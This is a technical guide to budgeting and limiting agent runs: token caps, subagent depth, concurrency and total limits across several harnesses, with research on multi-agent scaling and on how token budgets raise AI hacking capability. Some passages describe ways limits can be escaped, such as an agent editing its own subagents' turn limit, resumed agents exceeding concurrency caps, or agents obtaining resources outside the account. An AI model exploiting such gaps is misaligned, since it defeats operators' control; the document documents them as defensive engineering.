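| Hosted model, light tools | The rate limit or the money for tokens | Token budget or spend cap | A cheap command that starts a large job |
| Hosted model, heavy tools | Memory or processors, or money for tokens if the model is expensive | Machine quota and token budget | Harmful actions that need little of either |
| Operator's own weights, light tools | Accelerator speed or memory | Accelerator quota with an end time | One run taking another's share; more tokens from a smaller model |
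| Operator's own weights, heavy tools | Accelerators or the tools' machines | A separate quota for each, with an end time | Idle reserved capacity that better scheduling could turn into more work |
| Agents that can rent machines | Whatever the cloud account allows | Cloud quota and token budget | Resources obtained outside the account |

An operator needs limits on both inference and infrastructure when an agent can start work that continues without model calls, or when neither cost is small enough to ignore. For GPT-6.1 Sol, machines are a third of the total cost, so limiting only one resource would leave a substantial part of the bill uncapped. Both limits are also needed when agents can exchange one resource for the other, for example by renting accelerators and running an open model after their hosted tokens run out. Even in ordinary use, OpenAI's *Subagents* warns, deeper layers of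 subagents in Codex increase both token use and local resource consumption.

Both limits have to apply when a run stops, because refusing further model calls doesn't necessarily end a build or simulation that an agent has already started. In Claude Code, a stopped workflow stays in the task list while any of its agents' processes are still running, and stopping it again sends those processes another signal to exit. Jobs on rented machines may be harder to stop from the harness, so each should have its own time limit, set when it starts.

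## Choosing the size of the budget

A good cap is the point where further tokens no longer add enough success to justify their cost. The cap may need to be lower if success at the task could itself be dangerous. Choosing either cap requires evidence about how extra tokens and agents affect success.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The multi-agent system used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, while the single agent used Opus 4. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the search among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent failed to find them by searching step by step.

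Anthropic attributed the advantage mainly to token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought that to 95%. Anthropic's agent teams usually use 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents use four times as many. If those ratios held in the internal evaluation, the winning team used nearly four times as many tokens as the agent it beat. A single agent with as many tokens as the team might have closed some of the gap.

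The 80% figure doesn't prove that raising a token cap would raise success. An agent that finds a promising lead keeps following it, so progress can increase token use, just as more tokens can help an agent make progress. The figure also depends on how widely token use varied in the sample. If some runs had far too few tokens to finish, token use would explain much of the variance even if no run gained from using more tokens than usual. In the coding runs that Bai and colleagues studied, accuracy levelled off as token use rose.

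Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. An operator considering a much larger budget should therefore check whether a better model would achieve the same improvement for less money.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompts and tools stayed the same. A team also had the same maximum number of iterations as a single agent, so each member had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

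They tried four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directed the other agents and reviewed their work. The agents in a decentralized team debated with one another, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The table shows how success changed relative to a single agent:

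| Task | Best team | Worst team |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
| Software issues | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

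The financial tasks suited teams because agents could look into different sources at the same time. Centralized teams raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. Most steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. A single agent took three turns to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to three different agents, then spent much of its budget on messages between them.

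Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. But decentralized teams still did slightly better on the office tasks, where single agents averaged 62.9%. The fitted model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It explained only about 37% of the variance in performance, so it is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting a score.

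The comparison matched iterations instead of tokens, and the teams had coordination overheads of 58% to 515% relative to a single agent, so they probably used more tokens. That makes the teams' losses more convincing than their gains. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, and all the models are now more than a year old.

An operator can also split a budget into separate attempts at the whole task. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four general-purpose agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a GPU program run faster. At each token count, they rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

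Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several of the agents improved faster than that early in a session, but all had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. Once an agent falls below it, starting again is a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session (a win rate of about 82%) and 355 points higher than ten short ones (about 89%).

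This approach needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt. These problems had one because a program scored every solution. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark study of ten models, found that agents were poor at recognizing which of their own answers was right, which limited the benefit of parallel attempts. Performance also plateaued as runs got longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel attempts helped most on plain question answering and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a code repository.

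Adding agents also changes how many tokens each one uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams of different sizes building web applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total increased throughout. Beyond about eight agents, total use grew faster than the number of agents. The result is about token use, so a team of eight won't necessarily produce the best software.

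### A model of when a team is worth its cost

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a mathematical explanation for these mixed results. In their model, each of N agents spends x tokens on its work and sends a report of m tokens. The sender writes those m tokens and the receiver reads them. If every agent reports directly to one orchestrator, the total cost is:

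N(x + 2m)

The orchestrator has to fit all the reports into its context window of W tokens, so it can use at most W/m reports of m tokens each. A window of a million tokens holds 500 reports of 2,000 tokens or 100 reports of 10,000. Any agents beyond that number use tokens without contributing to the answer.

The model's estimate of the tokens a report uses is too low for an ordinary harness, because the orchestrator rereads the report on every later turn. Even with this rereading, a report uses few tokens compared with the roughly three million that the example agent uses for its work.

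A flat team usually stops improving long before the window is full, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose several agents estimate a number and the orchestrator averages their answers. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors. If the reports lose no information, the average has this fraction of a single agent's squared error:

(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

When ρ is 0.2, five agents reduce the squared error to 36% of its original size, 50 agents to 21.6% and 500 agents to 20.2%. Adding more agents can never reduce it below 20%. Going from 50 agents to 500 uses ten times as many tokens and removes only another 1.4 percentage points of error.

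If the reports don't all fit in one context window, intermediate agents have to combine them in groups of b and pass one report per group upward. These extra layers only work around the window's size limit. Liu, Kong and Pei prove that an orchestrator able to read every report directly could always do at least as well as one that received summaries.

For a yes-or-no question decided by majority vote, they calculate how each layer changes the agents' edge over guessing. When the edge is small, a layer multiplies it by about:

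α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f)

Here γ is the fraction of the edge that remains after an agent puts its conclusion into a report, and f is the gain from a majority vote among b independent agents, which is 1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five. If α is above 1, layers strengthen a weak signal until it reaches a ceiling. If α is 1 or less, the signal shrinks at each layer, and a deep tree does little better than guessing.

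With groups of five, α is 1.53 when ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, so adding layers helps. If ρ is 0.6 and γ is 0.7 instead, α is 0.945 and adding layers makes the answer worse.

The tree is worthwhile only if it also beats a single agent that gets all the tokens. Suppose the single agent's edge is proportional to x^β and the tree's edge is proportional to N^s, where s = log α / log b. Before the tree reaches its ceiling, it can win only if s is greater than β and the budget is large enough. In the example with α = 1.53, s is 0.26, so doubling the number of agents increases the edge by about 20%. If doubling one agent's tokens would increase its edge by more than that, it is better to run one agent for longer.

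There is still little evidence for the model. Liu, Kong and Pei tested it in simulations that follow its assumptions, and they cite the results of Kim and colleagues as broadly consistent with it. The model also assumes that all agents answer the same question, whereas an orchestrator usually gives its subagents different parts of a task.

The model also leaves out the tokens needed to start an agent. For averaged estimates with β = 0.3, ρ = 0.2, groups of five and 2,000-token reports, its formula gives about 4,500 tokens of work per agent, less than half the 10,000 tokens that the example subagent reads before it starts work. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure, especially how often agents fail on the same tasks, than for calculating a team size.

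### How a token budget limits capability

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests with the security company Irregular. Models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking exercise. Their success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

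AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the model can complete 80% of the time. On narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, extended the best models' horizon about sevenfold, from about two hours to 14. If the relationship is smooth between those budgets, halving a cap would shorten the horizon by a little over a third.

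Longer exercises show a similar pattern. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's tests of seven models on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

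AISI published these results to warn evaluators that small budgets make models look less capable than they are. They also suggest that an operator who sets a small budget loses some of a model's capability. With a 10-million-token cap, no model AISI tested would have completed The Last Ones in a single attempt.

Outside cybersecurity, the effect varies. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested models on software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, counting input, output and reasoning tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the budget evaluators normally use. AISI's explanation is that tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A fairly small budget may therefore be enough for agents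 that write reports they can't test.

Extra tokens can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), an experiment with two older reasoning models, found that accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Those models answered questions without tools, so the figure is weak evidence of where an agent's performance would peak.

A token cap that limits capability today may soon stop doing so. At a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the network attack rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets. A cap between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens that is safe for one model could therefore be much too high for its successor.

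Capping each agent separately also limits capability less than it appears to. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each 2-million-token attempt at a task had an independent 5% chance of success, 25 agents making one attempt each would have a 72% chance of at least one success, using the same 50 million tokens in total. Tasks that need a long chain of steps are harder to solve this way, but agents that save their progress can continue one another's work. To limit capability, the operator therefore has to cap the group's total tokens as well as each agent's.

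A spending cap set only for financial reasons is unlikely to have this effect. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Many companies would consider that trivial for a useful task, even though it pays for most of the capability in these tests.

### Telling an agent what it has left

A hard cap can stop an agent halfway through its work and waste the tokens it has already used. If the agent knows its budget, it may be able to choose a shorter method or finish a smaller part of the task.

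The simplest approach is to put rules in the prompt. Anthropic told its lead research agent to use one agent and 3–10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Such rules depend on the lead agent correctly estimating how hard a question is.

The harness can also report the remaining budget as the agent works. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with search agents in which allowing more tool calls didn't improve results on its own. Results did improve when the researchers told large models their total and remaining budget and also gave them strategies for planning and checking answers.

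Lamb and colleagues found that showing smaller models their total and remaining budget every turn wasn't enough for them to reliably finish tasks within it. They tested two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on tasks that involved writing code to operate simulated apps. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time.

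### Training an agent to stay within a budget

Lamb and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. They compared eleven ways of setting the reward. Four of them show the main choices:

| Method | What happens at the budget limit | Average gap to the best method |
| :- | :- | -: |
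| Trunc | The attempt stops at the limit. | 7.56 points |
| Gate | The attempt continues, but earns nothing. | 3.33 points |
| Gate-Neg | The attempt continues, but earns −1. | 6.00 points |
| Dual | The attempt continues and incurs a penalty that depends partly on how far over it goes. | 2.92 points |

The gap is measured in percentage points of tasks completed within budget. Gate probably did better than Trunc because the model could learn from what it did after overspending, whereas Trunc removed those actions from training. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

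Training also changed how many calls the agents made to the simulated apps in each step. Agents trained with several of the budget-based rewards made about 1.9 calls per step when limited to ten steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 when limited to 32. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget. The trained agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

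No method kept agents within budget every time, so training doesn't remove the need for an enforced cap. The experiments used small models, and each trained model handled only one kind of budget, such as steps or tokens. The experiments also tested one agent at a time, so they don't show whether an orchestrator could learn to divide a budget among subagents.

### Choosing the team to fit the budget

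Another approach is to choose the models and team structure before the run starts. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages. In the first, an optimization program chooses which models to use. It gives each stronger model more weight than any set of weaker ones that fits the budget, then picks the set of two or more models with the greatest total weight within that budget.

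Suppose each call uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the prices in the study, a call to DeepSeek-V3 costs about 0.12 cents and a call to the weaker GPT-4.1 nano costs 0.045 cents. With a budget of 0.3 cents, the program would choose two DeepSeek-V3 agents and, with the money left over, one GPT-4.1 nano agent.

In the second stage, a trained policy selects how the agents work together. They can work one after another or in parallel, review and revise one another's answers, or follow a planner. During training, the policy received a reward for success, a bonus for using less of the budget on a successful task, and a large penalty for going over budget. After training, it tended to choose simple arrangements when budgets were tight.

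BAMAS was about as accurate as three existing multi-agent systems on school mathematics, harder mathematics and short programming problems, and it cost up to 86% less. The comparison doesn't show that a team was necessary, because BAMAS can't choose to use just one agent. The other systems also did little to control their costs, so it was fairly easy to cost less than they did.

BAMAS would need better cost estimates for long-running agents. It assumes 500 input tokens per call, while the example agent averages 59,000. It also uses the longest output from 50 sample problems as an upper limit, which is reasonable for short answers but risky when one attempt can use many times more tokens than another.

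### Setting the cap from a trial

An operator can combine these findings by running a small sample of real tasks with a high cap and recording how many tokens each success took. These records show how the same attempts would have turned out under lower caps, without rerunning them. The table below uses invented results for 100 attempts. It assumes that attempts stop when they succeed, that failed attempts continue to the cap, and that the token counts of successes between one cap and the next average halfway between the two.

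| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total tokens | Tokens per success | Tokens per extra success |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 million | 10 | 95 million | 9.5 million | – |
| 2 million | 30 | 175 million | 5.8 million | 4 million |
| 4 million | 55 | 290 million | 5.3 million | 4.6 million |
| 8 million | 65 | 450 million | 6.9 million | 16 million |
| 16 million | 68 | 718 million | 10.6 million | 89 million |

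The average cost per success is lowest at a cap of 4 million tokens. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for this low point because a smaller cap stops too many attempts before they succeed, while a larger one mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong.

A cap above the low point can be better, because some tasks are worth more than their average cost. The last column shows what each additional success costs. At the example agent's average price of about 54 cents per million tokens, raising the cap from 4 million to 8 million tokens costs about $9 for each extra success, and raising it from 8 million to 16 million costs about $48. An operator who values a finished task at $20 should therefore choose 8 million.

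The sample has to be large enough to support the choice. Anthropic found that about 20 queries were often enough to reveal large improvements, such as a rise in success from 30% to 80%. Twenty attempts would provide very little information about the top of this table, where only three of 100 attempts succeeded after 8 million tokens. If the decision depends on those late successes, the operator should run more of the difficult tasks.

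The trial should also compare different numbers of agents with the same total budget, such as one agent with 12 million tokens and three with 4 million each. The orchestrator's tokens should count toward the total. If the agents will know their budget in normal use, the operator should repeat the trial at the chosen cap, because that knowledge may change how they work.

If the concern is capability, the operator needs a second curve for tasks that the agents shouldn't be able to complete. The cap should be below the point where agents start to complete those tasks, with a margin for repeated attempts and for methods the trial didn't include. If the harmful tasks need no more tokens than the useful ones, no token cap can block the harmful tasks without also blocking useful ones, and the operator will have to restrict tools or access instead.

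Each new model needs its own trial. A better model may finish the same work with fewer tokens, allowing a lower cap, or it may make good use of a budget that its predecessor would have wasted. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so the new trial should include the old tasks as well as harder ones. The best number of agents can also change, because a team may add nothing if a single agent now succeeds most of the time.

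## Capping the depth, concurrency and total number of subagents

A harness can keep a run near its planned size by limiting how many agents it launches, how many turns each one takes and how long each one runs. Most harnesses set only some of these limits by default, so a run can usually still grow in the ways left unlimited.

The defaults below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation and from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and direct through chat apps. OpenAI also offers developers two services in which its own harness launches the subagents: a multi-agent beta in its Responses API and an Agents API. A dash means the documentation gives no default.

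| Harness and date of documentation (2026) | Layers of subagents | Running at once | Total | Limit on each agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code subagents, 29 November | 3 | 20 in the session | No limit | Turns, if the operator sets them |
| Claude Code workflows, 25 October | – | 16 | 1,000 per run | – |
| Codex, 17 June | 1 | 6 open threads | – | 30 minutes for batch workers |
| Responses API beta, 22 November | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree | No fixed limit | – |
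| Agents API, 27 October | – | 6 | – | – |
| OpenClaw, 25 October | 5 | 8 per parent, but only 5 active children | – | Running time, if the operator sets it |

The Codex row is the oldest, so it is the most likely to have changed. None of these makers publishes measurements to support its numbers, so the numbers are better read as engineering judgments than as tested safe values.

### How a harness refuses a launch

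A harness can enforce a cap on subagents by withholding the tool that launches them, returning an error or making the new agent wait. The choice affects what the model does next and how many tokens it uses.

When the harness can check a limit in advance, the cleanest way to enforce it is to withhold the tool that launches subagents. Claude Code doesn't give the Agent tool to a subagent at the depth limit, so the subagent does the work itself and returns one summary. This prevents the model from wasting a turn on a launch that would fail.

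A concurrency limit is harder to handle this way because a slot may open at any moment. When 20 subagents are running, Claude Code leaves the tool in place and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Each refused launch still takes a turn, and an agent in a loop could retry hundreds of times. For the example agent, rereading its average context costs a little over a cent each time with caching.

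Claude Code also returns an error when a fork at the depth limit calls the Agent tool. The tool stays in the fork's list, presumably so that the fork can still read its parent's cache, which requires the two tool lists to be identical.

Queueing suits a script with a long list of items. A workflow that launches one agent for each of 400 files runs 16 at a time and starts another whenever one finishes. All 400 agents eventually run, so queueing doesn't save tokens.

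A queue can also deadlock a nested run. Suppose a tree of agents shares four slots, and four orchestrators each launch a child and wait for its answer. If waiting agents keep their slots, none of the children can start, so none of the orchestrators can finish. A harness can avoid this by freeing the slots of waiting agents or by giving each parent its own slots. It can also return an error instead of queueing the child, so that the orchestrator can do the work itself.

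With OpenAI's two hosted services, the operator's software can't refuse to launch a subagent, because OpenAI's harness carries out the launch and OpenAI tells developers not to execute it themselves. In the Agents API, an application can count subagents from the event that reports each new one, but the subagent already exists when the event arrives. The operator therefore has to rely on the limits OpenAI provides. The Responses API has a cap on concurrency but none on depth or the total number of subagents.

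### Depth and active children

A depth limit caps the number of layers but not the number of agents in each one. With a limit of one layer, an orchestrator can still launch a thousand subagents, one batch after another. But those subagents can't launch any of their own, so a single agent is responsible for every launch, which makes the run easier to follow.

OpenAI says it keeps Codex at one layer of subagents because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, as each new agent follows the same instruction. It adds that the cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper trees.

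In *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, Codex compares a subagent's depth with the limit when the subagent starts, and turns off its feature for working with other agents if it has reached the limit. OpenClaw likewise gives agents in the last layer no tools for launching others. It also applies the current setting to existing sessions, so lowering the limit during a run removes the tools from agents that already have them. Stopping children that are already running requires a separate command, which OpenClaw passes down the tree.

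The operator can also stop particular kinds of agent from launching others. In Claude Code, leaving Agent out of a subagent's tool list does this at any depth. A main agent's definition can instead limit which types it may launch by listing them in parentheses after the word Agent. Claude Code ignores this list in a subagent's definition, so a reviewer subagent that should launch only verifiers can launch subagents of any type.

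A depth limit also has to cover every tool that can launch agents. Claude Code removes the Workflow tool from ordinary subagents, which prevents a subagent in the third layer from starting a workflow of 1,000 more agents. Forks skip this restriction and receive the same tools as their parent. Fork mode lets the model start forks on its own, so an operator who depends on the restriction should test what a fork can do or turn fork mode off.

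A cap on active children limits how wide the tree can be at any moment. OpenClaw allows each agent five active children by default and lets the operator set the cap from 1 to 20. The cap's stated purpose is to prevent runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator, but a parent can launch another child whenever one finishes, so the cap doesn't limit how many children a parent has over its lifetime.

### What a concurrency cap counts

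A concurrency cap slows a run but doesn't limit the total number of subagents. How much it slows the run depends heavily on whether the cap applies to the whole tree of agents or to each parent separately.

OpenClaw's documentation described its limit of eight as a global cap in September, but as a limit for each spawning session in October. The October version added that the children of a nested orchestrator don't share the first agent's slots. Because this wording is newer and much more explicit, operators of current versions should plan for eight per parent.

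This makes an enormous difference in a deep tree. The table gives the most subagents that could run at once when each parent has up to five active children, counting parents that are waiting for results:

| Depth limit | Eight slots for the whole tree | Eight slots for each parent |
| :- | -: | -: |
| 1 layer | 5 | 5 |
| 2 layers | 8 | 30 |
| 3 layers | 8 | 155 |
| 5 layers (the default) | 8 | 3,905 |

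Under the October description, the eight slots have no effect at the default settings, because a parent can have at most five active children. If the operator raised that cap to eight or more, the slots would become the limit, but five layers could then contain up to 37,448 agents. The practical way to limit concurrency in OpenClaw is therefore to lower the depth.

Few runs would come near 3,905 agents. At the example agent's rate, that many agents would read about 460 million tokens a minute, and the provider's rate limit would slow them long before that. But an operator who expected eight agents could easily get 30 or 100.

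Harnesses also differ in when an agent stops taking up a slot. The Responses API counts only subagents with an active turn, so a subagent that has finished its turn doesn't count, even if it keeps its context. Codex counts open threads. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users report that Codex often leaves a subagent's thread open after the work is done, so finished agents keep taking up slots. One user suggests telling Codex to close each thread when its subagent is done. These are only a few users' accounts, but they illustrate how a cap on open threads can block new work while little or nothing is running.

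Codex's thread cap may not work with a newer version of its multi-agent system. agent-sh's *CDX-CFG-029*, a rule for a program that checks configuration files, treats the two as incompatible. The rule dates from April 2026, so a later release may have resolved the conflict.

### Agents that don't count toward Claude Code's limit

Claude Code's limit of 20 has several documented exceptions, and together they mean that it isn't a firm maximum.

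The largest exception to the concurrency limit on ordinary subagents is ultracode, a setting that makes the model plan a workflow for every substantive task. Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit while ultracode is on. Anthropic explains that a person who turns it on has already agreed to large runs. That may be reasonable for someone working alone, but the person who turns it on isn't always the one who pays. Company administrators have no setting that blocks only ultracode, so to enforce the limit for everyone they have to turn workflows off entirely.

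Resumed subagents are another exception. When the model sends a message to a subagent that has finished, the subagent can start running again with its full history. It takes a new slot, but Claude Code doesn't check whether one is free. Suppose 20 subagents finish, and the orchestrator launches 20 more, then sends a follow-up question to each of the first 20. Forty subagents are now running despite a limit of 20. Subagents can also send these messages if they have the messaging tool, so the count can rise without the orchestrator doing anything.

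Resumed agents also tend to use a lot of tokens. If the orchestrator resumes the example agent after 50 turns for another 50, the agent reads about 8 million more tokens, because it rereads the earlier history on every new turn.

A fork that a person starts by hand takes up a slot but can start even when none are free. This exception is less of a concern because a person has to type a command for each fork.

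Workflow agents don't use these slots, so a session with 20 ordinary subagents and one workflow can have 36 agents running at the default settings.

### The total number of agents

Of these limits, only a total spawn cap directly bounds how many agents a run can launch. It doesn't limit the size of each agent. Claude Code has a total cap for workflows but not for ordinary subagents.

Until August 2026, Claude Code also limited each session to 200 subagents. Anthropic removed that cap so that long sessions could keep launching subagents, but kept the limits on depth and concurrency. The change makes sense for somebody who keeps one session open for days, because 200 small jobs over a week aren't a runaway process. But it also removed the only limit on an orchestrator that launches small batches forever. A cap on each task that reset with every new request would have avoided both problems.

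The workflow cap has a similar gap because it applies to each run separately. If a single request with ultracode on led to three workflows, they could launch 3,000 agents in total.

If an agent's output stops arriving for long enough, the workflow runtime restarts the agent from its original prompt, up to five times. The tokens from each abandoned attempt still count toward the run's total. If restarts don't count as new agents, 1,000 agents could make up to 6,000 attempts.

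The runtime also returns an error if a single call includes a list of more than 4,096 items. Anthropic's reason is that shortening the list instead would drop part of the work without notifying the script. A list of 4,096 files passes this check, but a script that needs one agent per file would reach the cap of 1,000 agents with 3,096 files left.

The agent caps bound the cost of a runaway script, as Anthropic says, but only loosely. A thousand agents like the example would read 2.95 billion tokens and cost about $1,600 with caching. With the same starting context and the same number of tokens added each turn, they would read 190 million tokens if each stopped after 10 turns and 10.9 billion if each took 100, a 57-fold difference under the same cap.

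### Turns and running time

A cap on the total number of subagents is much more useful when each agent's work is also limited. In Claude Code, the operator can set a maximum number of turns in a subagent's definition. With 25 turns instead of 50, the example agent reads 850,000 tokens, 71% fewer.

Together with the context window, a turn limit gives a true upper bound. One turn can't process more than one full window, so a run can't use more than about:

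agents × turns per agent × context window

For 1,000 agents with 50 turns each and a context window of a million tokens, the bound is 50 billion tokens. This is 17 times the estimate for the example agents, which is too loose for a budget but shows the worst case. An agent that reads large files can come much closer to the bound. If each turn added 25,000 tokens, the size of a large documentation page, an agent would read 7.75 million tokens in 25 turns, nine times as many as the example agent reads in that time.

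When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code returns what it has produced and marks it as partial. The orchestrator can then resume the subagent, so the limit does not necessarily end its work. This is useful if the orchestrator judges well which work deserves more turns, but otherwise it can keep extending a subagent that is making no progress.

The operator also has to protect the file that contains the limit. Claude Code detects changes to a subagent's definition within seconds and applies them to the next launch. An agent with permission to edit the file could therefore raise the turn limit for its own subagents, perhaps while trying to fix a task that keeps stopping early. Definitions that an administrator installs override others with the same name, so they are a safer place for the limit.

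A time limit caps how long an agent can hold a slot. OpenClaw's sample configuration gives each subagent 900 seconds, and a value of 0 turns the limit off. At two turns a minute, the example agent could take 30 turns in 900 seconds and use about 1.2 million tokens. Codex has a batch tool that launches one worker per row of a spreadsheet file and stops each after 1,800 seconds by default. The example agent finishes in 1,500 seconds, so that limit wouldn't affect it.

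Time limits don't reliably control token use. A faster model takes more turns in the same period, while an agent waiting for a slow test suite may run out of time having used few tokens. Unlike turn limits, though, time limits also stop agents that are stuck on a tool and making no model calls.

Claude Code's workflow runtime has a timer that restarts an agent if it stops producing output, but an agent that keeps producing output can run indefinitely.

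### How the defaults changed in 2026

At the start of June 2026, Claude Code's subagents couldn't launch subagents of their own. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) announced that they could. According to a guide by Kno2gether, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced a cap of five layers on 9 June. Nesting was on by default, but the official documentation still described it as impossible.

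By late November, Anthropic had lowered the default to three layers without giving a reason. With a fan-out of five, the change cuts the largest possible tree from 3,906 agents to 156. Nesting arrived in version 2.1.172, but the limit of 20 concurrent subagents requires version 2.1.217, so operators can't assume that older installations have the limit.

OpenClaw's default depth limit was originally one layer of subagents, and by September it was five. The later documentation suggests lowering the limit to create agents that can't delegate, but doesn't explain why the default is five.

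Codex kept its default maximum depth but made it adjustable when change #12251 replaced a constant in the code with a setting. OpenAI documented the setting in April with defaults of one layer and six threads, and both defaults were unchanged in June.

In May, OpenAI said that Codex launched subagents only when a person explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI had added a setting called Ultra, which lets the model delegate suitable work without being asked. A depth limit of one matters more under Ultra, because people can no longer avoid subagents by not asking for them.

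These changes don't point to an agreed value. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep subagents to one layer, but its Responses API has no fixed depth limit, only a default limit of three active subagents. An operator should therefore write down the limits a run needs and set them explicitly. A default can change with an ordinary software update, and in at least one case its description changed while its name and number stayed the same.

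### Settings for three sizes of run

The following values are starting points based on the example agent, and results from a trial run should replace them. The token and cost figures exclude the orchestrator and are calculated as if every subagent used all its turns.

| | Cautious | Ordinary | Large |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Layers of subagents | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Active children per parent | 3 | 5 | 16 |
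| Running at once, whole tree | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Total subagents | 10 | 40 | 500 |
| Turns per subagent | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Running time per subagent | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Tokens read | 8.5 million | 118 million | 1.48 billion |
| Cost with caching | $7 | $64 | $800 |

The cautious settings suit a first run on an unfamiliar task, or a run that nobody will watch. An orchestrator with ten subagents can still divide a job into parts and check the results. If it needs an eleventh, it has to stop and report, which gives the operator a chance to see why. Even with these settings, agents that filled a million-token context on every turn could use 250 million tokens, so the run also needs a token budget.

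For ordinary work, a limit of two layers lets a subagent hand off a few checks of its own. If the main agent launched five subagents and each of those launched five more, there would be 30, so a limit of 40 in total leaves some room for repeated work. A limit of eight running at once is just under the nine that a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute supports when all of them reach their peak together.

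The large settings are for a script that works through a list, such as the 400-file audit, so one layer of subagents is enough. With 16 running at a time, 500 agents like the one in the example would take about 13 hours.

Each harness can directly enforce only some of the limits in a column. For the cautious run in Claude Code, the operator can set the depth variable (CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH) to 1, the concurrency variable (CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS) to 3 and the maxTurns field of each subagent definition to 25, and must keep Ultracode off. The closest settings in Codex are a depth of 1 and a cap of three threads. In OpenClaw, a depth of 1 and a cap of three active children have the same effect whether OpenClaw's separate concurrency limit is global or per parent.

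Claude Code has no setting that limits the total number of ordinary subagents, but the operator can add a limit with a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call. For a limit of ten, the hook would count calls to the Agent tool and block any after the tenth. It should also check the messaging tool, since resumed subagents don't go through Agent. The counter has to handle simultaneous launches, or two runs of the hook could both read a count of nine and allow an eleventh subagent. The operator should confirm that the hook blocks a launch, because on macOS and Linux a hook file without execute permission fails and lets the call through.

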